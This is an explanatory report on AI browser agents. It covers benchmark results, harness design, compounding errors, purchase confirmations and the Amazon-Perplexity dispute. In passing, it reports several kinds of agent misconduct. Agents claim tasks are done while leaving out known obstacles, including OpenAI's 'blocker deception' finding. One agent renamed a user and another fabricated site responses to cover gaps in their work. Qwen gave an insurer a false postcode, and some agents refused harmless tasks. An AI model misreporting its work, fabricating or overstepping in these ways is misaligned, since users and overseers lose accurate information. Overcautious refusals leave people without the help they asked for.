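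Han's first official entry already included the coordinate repair and scored 31.0 out of 100. Three more rounds of repairs, with the same model, raised the score to 57.0 and earned second place. About seven of the first ten points gained came from getting through more tasks before time ran out, rather than from answering more accurately. Each score comes from a single run, but a 26-point rise over 100 tasks is probably too large to be due to chance alone. The contest used different tasks from the leaderboard, so the 57.0 does not mean Han's agent is better than the one that scored 47% there.

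Han also sorted 100 practice tasks by the best result the agent achieved on each. The agent got about 55 right. Another 16 involved sites that Han's network could not reach, and 13 had reference answers that were out of date or defined differently. Around ten failed because of puzzles, awkward controls or charts, or the contest's own rules. Only three failed because the agent took a wrong path or made a wrong decision. Counting only the best run leaves out bad choices the agent made on other tries, so three is a low estimate. Even so, it suggests that on real websites a good model may fail more tasks because of the controls than Chung and colleagues' figures imply.

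### Checking what happened

After each action, the agent needs an up-to-date view of the page. If the harness takes the screenshot too early, it shows the old page or a half-loaded one, and the model may repeat an action that has already worked. Han replaced a fixed three-second pause after opening a page with a wait that ends as soon as the page stops changing, or after eight seconds at most. Letting the agent reload a page rescued two tasks stuck on a loading screen.

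The harness can also report the result wrongly. When Han's agent clicked inside an embedded chart, the click worked, but the harness checked only the main page and reported that nothing had changed. The model then abandoned an action that had succeeded. A similar mistake at a shop's checkout could lead an agent to place the same order twice.

Accurate feedback alone did not stop the agent from repeating itself. Han added a note telling the model when an action had changed nothing, and tried it on ten tasks where the agent had been getting stuck this way. The model's written reasoning acknowledged the notes, but the agent kept repeating itself and failed all ten tasks. Han concluded that the harness had to enforce limits on repeated actions.

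A tool that let the model double-check a value in the page's text before answering did little better. The model used it on five of six test tasks but didn't correct any of those answers. Such a check helps only if the model looks in the right place, and it had searched for short, vague labels, one of which matched 124 places on the page.

### Office work in the browser

Web office programs were among the hardest parts of Xu and colleagues' simulated company for agents. By December 2026, the best agents had almost mastered these programs, at least on the 52 tasks in the Artificial Analysis office test.

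In each task, the agent gets a short brief and some files to edit. It works only from screenshots, with no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. It can click, type, scroll and switch tabs, and it has two hours and usually 120 turns. Code then checks the saved files item by item. For example, if the agent has to enter a missing total of 200 in a spreadsheet and save it, the code checks that the cell contains 200 and that the other cells are unchanged.

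GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to clicking, typing or saving errors. The programs they used require precise clicks on small cells, so this is good evidence that grounding is no longer a major weakness of leading models when the harness works properly.

Misreading the screen was the main remaining problem, causing 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models whose errors the firm examined. Most of the leading models' losses came from two tasks, "Memorial Cards" and "Music Charts", in which the agent has to follow a drawn line. Opus 5.5 lost points only on these two tasks, where it earned about half of the available points.

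Artificial Analysis tried to make the test harder, for instance by revising tasks until a model failed. None of its methods produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use, and the firm declared this kind of work solved.

That conclusion applies to a narrow kind of browsing. The files are ready for the agent, the brief describes the result, and the work stays in one company's office programs. The agent does not have to navigate unfamiliar public websites, buy anything or interpret an unclear request. Opus 5.5 did much worse on the wider range of applications in WebArena-Pro.

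### Code instead of clicks

Agents can do some tasks without a browser. Artificial Analysis ran the same office tasks with tools for running code and viewing images, so the model could edit the files directly. The top models scored two to three points higher with these tools. An attempt with Terra cost $0.087 instead of $0.17, and one with Opus cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. On a separate set of longer banking tasks, running code cut costs by about 80% for Terra and about 90% for GPT-6 Luna.

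Screenshots account for much of the expense of browsing. Han's harness sent the model the five most recent screenshots at every step, so the model took in about 83 times as much data as it wrote. Code can also read a number exactly from a file, which removes many chances to misread it.

Tests of computer use can therefore overstate the need for a screen. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* reports that about 15% of tasks in a popular benchmark of desktop computer work need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. Similarly, an early version of Han's web agent could go straight to any address, and 58% of its correct answers came from shortcuts such as querying a site's data directly or using a search engine. Han removed these shortcuts because the contest banned them.

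A user who only wants the right figure might prefer the shortcut, if the website permits it and the data are current. But code needs a file or a data connection, so it cannot replace the browser for every task.

### When the agent says it is done

People who hand over a task often see only the agent's final message, which is a poor guide to whether the work is right. In the office test, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them (87%) the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

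Suppose that an agent makes an error in 10% of its jobs, reports every good job as done, and gives the same unqualified report for 87.25% of the bad ones. The chance that a job reported as done contains an error is then

$\frac{0.10 \times 0.8725}{0.10 \times 0.8725 + 0.90} \approx 0.088$

or 8.8%. Reading the report would lower the owner's estimate of the risk only from 10% to 8.8%. The 400 attempts come from models of varying quality, and some of the errors may have been trivial, so the rate for a particular agent could be quite different.

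Most of these reports were probably mistaken rather than deceptive. The instructions told the model to finish when it judged the work complete, and a model that has misread 52 as 62 has no sign of a problem to report. Asking it to be more candid would not help, but checking the saved file against the original might.

OpenAI found a more worrying kind of false report in November 2026. In two of its tests, the new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the company's safety report, that the models already knew about these obstacles. The safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), calls the problem "blocker deception". The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests,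 and OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its programming tool, greatly reduce the omissions. The finding covers how the models report their work in general, so it does not show how often they leave out obstacles when using a browser.

Deception can also affect whether a model is released. In September 2026, OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relaying a New York Times story).

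Agents have also invented things to cover up gaps in their work. One agent that Xu and colleagues tested was supposed to question a coworker on the firm's chat system but could not find them, so it changed another user's name to that coworker's. In one of Han's early runs, the model wrote a series of imaginary steps in a single reply, including made-up responses from the website, and submitted an answer without having seen the data.

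The harm from a false report depends on what the person does next. Someone who reads that the coffee is on its way will not check the cart, and may learn of the mistake only when no parcel arrives. At work, a colleague may copy a wrong total into an invoice before anyone opens the original spreadsheet. In both cases, a report of failure would have been more useful, because the person could have fixed the problem while that was still easy.

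False reports also weaken arrangements in which a person steps in only when the agent asks for help. If the agent cannot find the requested coffee, substitutes another and reports only that the order is complete, the buyer has no reason to take over. The buyer would catch the substitution only by checking the order and noticing that the coffee was wrong.

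## Carrying a long task across several websites

Suppose the coffee buyer now asks the agent to compare 500-gram bags of ground decaf at three shops, list the prices with delivery in a spreadsheet and leave the best offer open in a tab. No single click is harder than before, but the agent still has to keep track of the decaf requirement on the third site and copy each price into the spreadsheet. It needs a new plan if a shop has sold out, and if it copied the price of the wrong bag, it has to detect the mistake and go back. It also has to decide when to stop comparing offers and start filling in the spreadsheet.

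Kerboua and colleagues found that the two leading agents on WebArena-Pro did worse on tasks that involved more than one site. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of 300 long tasks on computers and phones, gives examples of agents losing track. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another made five confirmed travel bookings. Each confirmation page would have looked fine by itself, but one booking was a duplicate and a booking the user needed was missing.

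### How small errors add up

If every step has to succeed, and each one succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before, an agent completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For an agent that gets 99% of its steps right on an 81-step task, that is

$0.99^{81} \approx 0.443$

or about 44%. To complete the same task 95% of the time, the agent would need

$p = 0.95^{1/81} \approx 0.9994$

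or 99.94% per step. That means one error in about 1,600 steps instead of one in 100.

The same assumptions give the longest task, $H$, that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate $s$ with per-step accuracy $p$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation, $H = \ln s / \ln p$, to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. An increase from 99% to 99.5% per step would barely show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task an agent has an even chance of completing, from 69 steps to 138.

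In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied similar reasoning to working time. If an agent fails at a constant rate and has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord offered the constant rate as a baseline and did not claim that real agents follow it exactly.

Agents can repair some of their mistakes, which improves their chance of finishing a long task. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes half of its errors. Its effective accuracy per step is then 99.5%, and its chance of completing an 81-step task rises from 44% to about 67%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. If it repaired about 94% of its errors, that chance would reach 95%, even if it made just as many errors.

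The risk also differs between tasks. By 2026 Ord had concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the data behind this conclusion can't distinguish a falling risk within each task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 0.2% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry 5%. The average risk at the first step is 2.6%. By the 51st step, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the average among the remaining tasks is about 0.6%, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed.

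### Two hundred tasks from browsing histories

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test of long tasks, built in April 2026. The researchers recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain, who went through their Chrome histories and wrote 2,380 descriptions of what they had been trying to do in each browsing session. A language model classified 71.8% of the descriptions as inaccurate, often because a person had described an aim, such as finding a good laptop, when the history showed only one product page. After corrections and a manual review, the researchers kept 696 sessions.

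Most of these sessions were short and stayed on one site, so the researchers built longer tasks from them. For 90 tasks, GPT-5.4 combined several related sessions into one request. For another 80, it expanded a single session into a much larger job, and people picked the best of 567 candidates. The researchers wrote the last 30. The subjects therefore come from real browsing, but most of the long workflows are model-generated guesses at what a person might ask for.

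One easy task in Odysseys is to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check whether a pot comes in a certain size and colour, and play a video about installing a dishwasher. A hard one is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, transport, lodging and local food at each stop, and put the plan in a document. The requests average 272 words and specify sites, price ranges and other details. Odysseys therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a long request, but is a weak test of whether it can guess what a user left out. The tasks also don't involve logging in or completing purchases.

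Each task has between 3 and 12 rubric items, with an average of 6.1. A model judge checks each item separately against the agent's screenshots and actions, and a task counts as complete only if the agent meets every item. On 120 runs, this method matched human verdicts on whole tasks 92.6% of the time. WebJudge, which gives a single verdict per run, matched them 75.2% of the time.

With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the rubric items on average and completed 44.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 met 55.4% and completed 33.5%. Opus completed 97.8% of easy tasks, 71.7% of medium ones and 11.0% of hard ones.

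### Failures gather in certain tasks

If Opus had failed rubric items independently, with the same chance of meeting each one, it would have completed roughly

$0.689^{6.1} \approx 0.10$

or 10% of the tasks. It completed more than four times as many. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in some tasks, which left many others with no failures at all. In the tasks Opus did not complete, it met only about 44% of the items on average.

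Difficulty explains part of this. Opus met 53.2% of the items on hard tasks, which implies an average of about 88% on the rest. Repeating the calculation separately for hard tasks and the rest, with about six items per task, predicts that Opus would complete 22% of all tasks, only half the actual figure. So even among tasks of similar difficulty, the failed items are concentrated in certain tasks. One mistake can cause several failures. For example, if the agent never opens the spreadsheet, it misses every item that depends on it.

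*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a broader test with 108 long tasks in web applications and desktop programs, shows the same pattern. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 77.67% and a completion rate of 44.33%. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. If the agent had missed checkpoints independently, it would have completed about one task in a thousand, far fewer than it did. But completion still fell towards zero on the longest workflows, while partial scores stayed high.

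This clustering helps users if they can recognise the failure-prone types of task before the agent starts. They can then do those tasks themselves and delegate the others, whereas they would have to check every long task if failures were random.

### Running out of steps

When Jang and colleagues raised the step limit on Odysseys from 100 to 200, Opus's completion rate rose from 44.5% to 76.5%, so many of its earlier runs had run out of steps rather than failed because of a mistake. The 44.5% rate is close to the 44% that the simple formula gives for an agent with 99% accuracy per step over Opus's average of 81.3 steps, but this is a coincidence, because the formula treats every extra step as another chance to fail.

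The extra steps did not help a weaker model, Qwen 3.5-9B, which had completed one of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and no more by step 200. It often switched between tabs without getting closer to finishing. Over the same stretch, Opus went from completing about 10% of those tasks to 65%.

Patience has a price, too. A 100-step run with Opus took about 30 minutes and cost $2.50, so a 200-step run would take about an hour and cost $5 at the same rate. The researchers measured efficiency by dividing the share of rubric items an agent met on each task, $s_i$, by the number of steps it took, $n_i$, and averaging over all $N$ tasks:

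$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n_i}$

A step is one call to the model. An agent that meets every item in 50 steps gets 2% for that task, and one that needs 100 steps gets 1%. GPT-5.4 had the best average, at 1.15%, and Opus had 1.06%. GPT-5.4 often put several actions into one call, while Opus always took one action per call.

The efficiency score can mislead a user who needs the whole job done, because an agent can score well by meeting a few easy items quickly and then stopping. GPT-5.4 mini scored 1.12%, ahead of Opus, even though it completed only 10.5% of the tasks.

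Even if every Opus run that reached the 200-step limit had eventually succeeded, the completion rate would have been 86%. At least 14% of the tasks therefore failed for other reasons. Jang and colleagues describe three common problems in the longer runs:

- Opus gathered information but never produced the result. While planning a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May and never wrote the summary the user had asked for.
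- It abandoned good progress for a shortcut that failed. In one task, it had opened seven or eight pages about clinical trials, then switched to fetching the data with a script. The document stayed empty, and the run met none of its seven rubric items.
- It got stuck on one part of a broad task. When asked to compare graduate programmes, it spent about 175 steps on Indiana University and ran out of steps before it could compare the programmes.

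Later models also had trouble turning research into a finished product. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and other systems on web tasks that end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Most had a full success rate near zero. Given the scores on the office test, the main obstacle for the newest models is unlikely to be typing into a spreadsheet, which is a separate task from collecting and organising the right material.

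### Newer scores on Odysseys

The latest score on Odysseys, from October 2026, is almost double the best original score. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave the model a terminal in place of a mouse and keyboard. The model writes short programs that control the browser and takes a screenshot only when it needs one. GPT-5.5 completed 88.0% of the tasks this way, including 85.3% of the hard ones.

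| Model | Way of working | Step limit | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Screenshots and clicks | 100 | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screenshots and clicks | 100 | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal (Webwright) | 100 | Not listed | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screenshots and clicks | 200 | Not listed | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal (CUAWright) | 100 | 69.7% | 77.5% |
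| GPT-5.5 | Terminal (CUAWright) | 100 | 85.3% | 88.0% |

The harness made more difference than the newer model. GPT-5.4 gained 44 points when it moved from clicks to CUAWright, and replacing it with GPT-5.5 added another 10.5. The step limit was the same, but a single step in the terminal can run a program that fills in a whole form or repeats the same search for 30 stadiums. In *Webwright*, an earlier version of the approach, Lu, Xu and colleagues argue that such programs also reduce the build-up of errors over long chains of actions. In the formula, a program that replaces ten clicks lowers $n$, although a bug in it can spoil all ten actions.

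Jang helped build both Odysseys and CUAWright, so a run by an unconnected group would help confirm the result. The 88.0% may also understate what the best agents can now do, because GPT-5.5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model in October. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.3 out of 100 on 180 different live-website tasks in Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), but that score includes partial credit, so it isn't a completion rate.

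### Planning ahead or one step at a time

An agent that spends 140 steps on hotel rates might do better with a plan that reserves some steps for the summary. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (March 2026), Shahnovsky and Dror compared two agents on the 812 WebArena tasks. One looked at each page and chose only its next action. The other wrote a complete numbered plan before starting and saw it again at every step, so that it would not forget the goal.

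| Measure | Step by step | Full plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 38.41% | 36.29% |
| Steps of a human solution that the agent matched | 82% | 58% |
| Departures from the human path followed by a return to it | 36% | 31% |
| Average number of steps | 15.0 | 20.2 |

People needed 7.9 steps on average. The gap of about two points in tasks completed could be due to chance, but the planning agent clearly strayed further from what people did. Its plans depended on guesses about pages it had not seen. One task asked how long it would take to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The plan left out switching the map to walking directions, a step that a person looking at the page would at once see was needed.

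Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is very weak by current standards. A stronger model might write better plans and recover more often when a plan goes wrong. The recovery figures are also rough, because an agent can leave the human path and still reach the goal.

Shahnovsky and Dror suggest planning ahead for fixed routines, such as publishing a scheduled post, and working step by step on sites that change unpredictably. They describe a third method, tree search, in which the agent tracks several possible routes, estimates which is closest to the goal and follows that one first. Tree search works best when the agent can return to an earlier page and try again, which is not always possible after it submits a form.

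An agent can write a correct plan and still fail to carry it out. On Odysseys, GPT-5.4 met no rubric items in seven runs. In four of these, it wrote a long, correct plan but ended the run after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser.

Dividing a broad task between several agents looks more promising. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager model assigns parts of the task to other agents that work in parallel. With Qwen3.6-27B in every role, the completion rate on Odysseys rose from 8.5% to 32.0%, and the median time fell by 46 minutes to just under two hours. This approach suits a request such as the stadium trip, where a single agent may never get past the first part.

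### Keeping notes and checking the result

A long run produces more text and images than a model can take in at once, so the harness has to shorten the record. CUAWright condenses it every 20 steps on web tasks. A summary can easily lose a detail such as one shop's delivery charge, but the agent can save such facts in a file and reopen it later.

When Lu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol not to create or change files through the terminal, its completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. The restriction stopped the model from keeping notes in files, but also from editing documents directly and building its own tools, so the loss of notes probably explains only part of the drop.

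Agents can also get around a blocked website without help. When a site refused access during the Odysseys runs, Opus 4.6 sometimes found an archived copy of the page, and in one case it retrieved a class timetable that way. An archived timetable may be out of date, though, so the agent's answer can still be wrong.

In Webwright, the model often reported success before it had finished. Lu and colleagues therefore made the harness reject "done" until the agent had run its final program in a fresh folder, saved screenshots and passed its own check. Later, in CUAWright, they added one agent to write a plan with success criteria and another to check the work against them. Completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 were slightly lower than with a single agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's median run grew from 101 turns to 151. The newer models already checked their own work, and the planning agent often wrote inaccurate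 criteria. For example, the criterion "five confirmed bookings" would have passed the agent that booked one item twice and left another out.

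## Live websites and the final step that cannot be undone

The Odysseys tasks never require an agent to log in or buy anything, and an order on one of WebArena-Pro's imitation sites costs nobody any money. Someone who wants an agent to buy the decaf needs it to work on a real shop's website, which adds difficulties that copies mostly lack:

- The shop may ask for a password, and then for a code from an email or text message.
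- Bot-detection software looks for signs that a program is controlling the browser. It may show a CAPTCHA or refuse to load the page.
- The address form may reject a postcode or phone number that doesn't fit the shop's format.
- The layout can change overnight or differ between customers, so a method that worked last week may fail today.
- The "Place order" button charges a card, and a buyer who gets the wrong coffee has to return it or keep it.

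### How to test a purchase without buying anything

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such tasks safely. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 153 state-changing tasks on 144 live sites. People supplied the task ideas by listing websites they regularly used and suggesting things to do there. Steel.dev quotes three of the tasks: ordering a pad thai with the note "no peanuts", applying for a one-bedroom flat in Toronto, and applying for the top-ranked software job in a list of search results.

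Every agent acts for the same invented customer, Alex Green of Toronto, and receives Alex's address, CV, email password and a fake credit card. The test excludes tasks that require a phone code or identity document, and tasks with several irreversible steps, so the scores do not cover some of the strictest checks on the web.

When a shopper presses "Place order", the browser sends the shop's server a message, called an HTTP request, that contains the order. ClawBench blocks that one message, a method the researchers call final-request interception:

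1. A person does the task first and identifies the request that would complete it, including the details it must contain.
2. The agent then works on the real site. Its searches, logins and form entries go through as usual.
3. If the agent's browser tries to send a request that matches the one from step 1, the software saves a copy and blocks it.
4. A model judge compares the agent's run with the person's run and decides whether the agent passed.

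In the human runs, the software blocked the final request every time and never blocked ordinary browsing.

The judge passes an agent that reaches the final request with the right details, or that does everything correctly up to a phone check it cannot complete. It fails an agent that cannot get past a CAPTCHA. The exception for phone checks may account for many of the passes. Across eight models, the judge passed about 215 of 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the interception. So at least 104 of the passing runs, nearly half, never sent the request that would have completed the task.

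### Scores on ClawBench

All eight models ran in the same harness, OpenClaw, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. A tool call is one command to the browser, such as a click.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost per task | Median tool calls | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 61 | 9.9 minutes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 37 | 10.4 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 61 | 28.9 minutes |
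| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | 60 | 12.0 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 63 | 9.6 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 39 | 15.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 4 | 3.3 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | 16 | 7.6 minutes |

The people who recorded the reference runs took a median of 4.4 minutes. Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not completed by any of the eight models, and none was completed by all eight. Sonnet 4.6 completed 10 of the 16 shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks. It scored 66.4% on WebArena-Verified, according to Neurohive's *ClawBench*, though the use of live sites is not the only difference between the two tests.

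GPT-5.4's score is a poor measure of its ability. In at least half of its runs, the browser sent no requests, so the agent never opened a website. The agent ended 85 runs itself, and on one insurance task it quit without taking any action. In a different harness, GPT-5.4 completed 77.5% of the long Odysseys tasks, so it can operate a browser.

Even the few GPT-5.4 passes are doubtful. The judge passed 10 of its runs and a human reviewer passed 13, but they disagreed on 23 of the 153 runs, so they passed none of the same runs. The judge was more reliable on Sonnet 4.6, where it agreed with the reviewer on 143 runs. The judge also ran on Sonnet 4.6, which might have made it lenient towards its own model, but the reviewer passed slightly more of these runs than the judge did.

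By July 2026, Sonnet's 33.3% was still the best score on Steel.dev's list. A second version of the benchmark has 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms, with more shopping, forms and sites that require a login. For this version, NAIL Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard* shows separately how often the agent triggers the final request and how often the content of that request also passes the judge.

In May, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* page listed one result for the new version, from the model Owl Alpha. The model tried to submit a final request in 63 tasks (48.46%) and passed 24 (18.46%). The other 39 requests would have gone out with a mistake, such as a wrong delivery address, if the software had not blocked them.

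Neither list had a score for the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5. Agents have improved a lot on other browser tests since April, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably score well above 33.3%.

### Three reasons for the same failing score

An agent that orders the wrong item, one that meets a bot wall and one that stops at the checkout all get zero. The first needs better skills, the second needs the site's cooperation, and the third may need only a word from its owner. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and labelled what had gone wrong, sometimes with more than one label per run. Their labels can be sorted by cause:

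| Cause | What happened | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not do it | Wrong product, invented details or endless repetition | 9 |
| The site blocked it | Bot detection | 8 |
| The agent did not commit | Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Unclear | Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |

The sample is small, but it suggests that lack of skill explains well under half of the best model's failures. If the sample is typical, bot detection affected about 31 of Sonnet's 102 failures, and without those tasks its success rate would have been about 42%.

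One task was to apply for a flat on Zillow, a property site. GLM-5 met a "Press & Hold" button meant to check that the visitor was human. It correctly recognised the bot check but could not get past it, either by holding the button for three seconds or by trying to fake touches and mouse presses with code. It then moved to another rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and went idle. An application on that site would not have been what the user asked for.

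Agents are easy to tell from people. In Zhang and colleagues' recordings, people left 191 to 271 milliseconds between keystrokes, while agents left 3 to 16. The agents also did not move the mouse between clicks. The researchers suggest that agents may need to interact more like people. But software that imitates human typing to get past a bot check hides what it is from the site's owner, who may have a good reason to keep it out.

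ClawBench probably makes this problem look worse than it is for some users, because each run began in a new browser with no history or saved logins. Agents that work in the user's own browser, such as Claude in Chrome and Google's auto browse, should meet fewer sign-up forms and perhaps fewer bot checks.

Some runs fail because the agent is unable to do the task. On Doodle, a scheduling site, agents had to create a poll with four possible meeting times. Qwen 3.5 switched to the calendar's month view because clicking through week by week would take too long, and it finished the task. Gemini 3 Flash sent a command in the wrong format, got an error message, and kept sending commands with the same fault until its time ran out. That error occurred in 125 of its 163 turns.

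Agents tended to make more tool calls when they failed. Among runs that started properly, Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the medians were 74 and 45. A user who sees an agent clicking for a long time can therefore take it as a bad sign, although long tasks also need more clicks and are more likely to fail.

Validation rules caused a subtler problem when Qwen 3.5 had to get car insurance quotes for Alex from Insurify, which serves only the United States. When the form rejected Alex's Toronto postcode, the agent entered 10001, a New York one, and continued through about 40 screens to a page of quotes. The judge passed the run, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a good recovery. But a driver in Toronto can't use a quote for a car kept in New York, and the agent had given an insurer a false address. Telling Alex that the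 site did not cover Canada would have been better, even though it would have counted as a failure.

The human reference can also lead the judge to fault a correct choice. In one task on DoorDash, a food-delivery site, the agent had to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets. Sonnet 4.6 put both in the cart, but the judge objected because the person in the reference had chosen two 10-piece boxes. The run failed anyway because the agent never completed the checkout.

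Six of the eight models had many failures in which the agent reached the final confirmation page but did not submit anything. Zhang and colleagues call this "last-mile hesitation". The name suggests that the agent was being cautious, but their main example does not fit it. Sonnet 4.6 put a cleanser and a serum in its cart at a cosmetics shop, opened the checkout and began to type Alex's street address, but the recording stops in the middle of the street name. An agent that had decided against the purchase would probably not have started typing the address, so a technical interruption seems more likely.

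The models also ended their runs in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131 of its 153 runs, GLM-5 reached the time limit in 69, and GPT-5.4 often quit early. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds, but they don't say how many of the early exits were refusals. More time might help GLM-5 complete some of its runs, but GPT-5.4 would first have to start the tasks.

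### When an agent should stop before paying

ClawBench's instructions give the agent full authority to act, state that the accounts and opinions are the user's own, and tell it not to ask for confirmation. The agent may stop only if it lacks information that it cannot reasonably infer. An agent that fills in the form correctly but then waits at "Place order" has therefore failed.

Many commercial products include the same pause on purpose, and users who had not given such broad permission would be right to complain if the agent skipped it. An agent should also stop, whatever its instructions, if the purchase no longer matches the request. For example, permission to buy coffee for under $15 does not cover an order that comes to $19 after a delivery charge.

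For cases in between, a simple calculation helps. Let $p$ be the chance that the order is wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong order, $q$ the chance that the buyer would spot the mistake when asked, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the buyer. Asking is worthwhile if

$p \, q \, L > c$

Suppose a wrong bag of coffee wastes $15, and the buyer can check an order in half a minute and always spots a mistake. If the buyer's time is worth $30 an hour, each check costs 25 cents. If the agent gets 5% of orders wrong, a check saves 75 cents on average, so it is worth making. At a 1% error rate, it saves only 15 cents, which is less than it costs. For a non-refundable $600 flight, a check saves $6 on average even at a 1% error rate.

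Some agents are far from the point where checks are no longer worthwhile. Owl Alpha got 39 of its 63 submissions wrong, and at that error rate a check on the coffee would save more than $9. But the formula assumes somebody is there to answer. If the buyer is asleep when the agent asks, the last bag may be sold by morning.

How the agent stops also matters. The buyer can finish in seconds if the agent keeps the full cart open and says that the order is waiting for approval. If the agent goes idle without a message, the buyer may assume that the coffee is on its way.

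Products vary widely in whether they pause for confirmation before a final commitment. In August 2026, Decodo ranked 45 agents, based partly on their makers' documentation and partly on trials. *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that purchases and other transactions were the weakest of ten areas, averaging 0.43 out of 2. Six agents got full marks for transactions, but only two of them, Amazon's Nova Act and ChatGPT Desktop, also had a documented pause before the final commitment. Seven products could run unattended in the background and had no documented confirmation step, though some may have an undocumented one. Prompt injection, where hostile page text redirects an agent, gives companies another reason to keep confirmations even as their agents make fewer mistakes.

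### Amazon's case against shopping agents

Some site owners deliberately keep agents out. In August 2025, Amazon updated its robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

That month it also tried to block Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and that its legal complaint alleges Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written on Amazon's behalf.

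Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Its main complaint is that Perplexity set up Comet so that it would not identify itself as an agent, and kept using the store after Amazon had told it to leave. Amazon argues that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). It also says that Comet puts customers' private data at risk and makes shopping worse for them. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* explains that traffic from agents also costs Amazon money, because it has to filter out false advert views before charging advertisers.

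Perplexity replies that customers have the right to use an assistant. In its view, the visitor to Amazon is the customer, and Comet is only a tool. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising income, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see adverts (quoted in Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

Both companies have money at stake. Perplexity wants people to use its browser. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and has tested "Buy For Me", which buys products from other companies' websites. So Amazon does not object to shopping agents in general, and its chief executive has said it is talking to possible partners. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, since a shop can't easily investigate a suspicious order if it doesn't know software placed it. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, so Perplexity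 has little reason to comply unless Amazon promises to let it in.

Courts have disagreed about whose permission an agent needs. On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred Comet's assistant from Amazon while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that the assistant needed Amazon's permission, regardless of what the customer had allowed. Eight days later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold.

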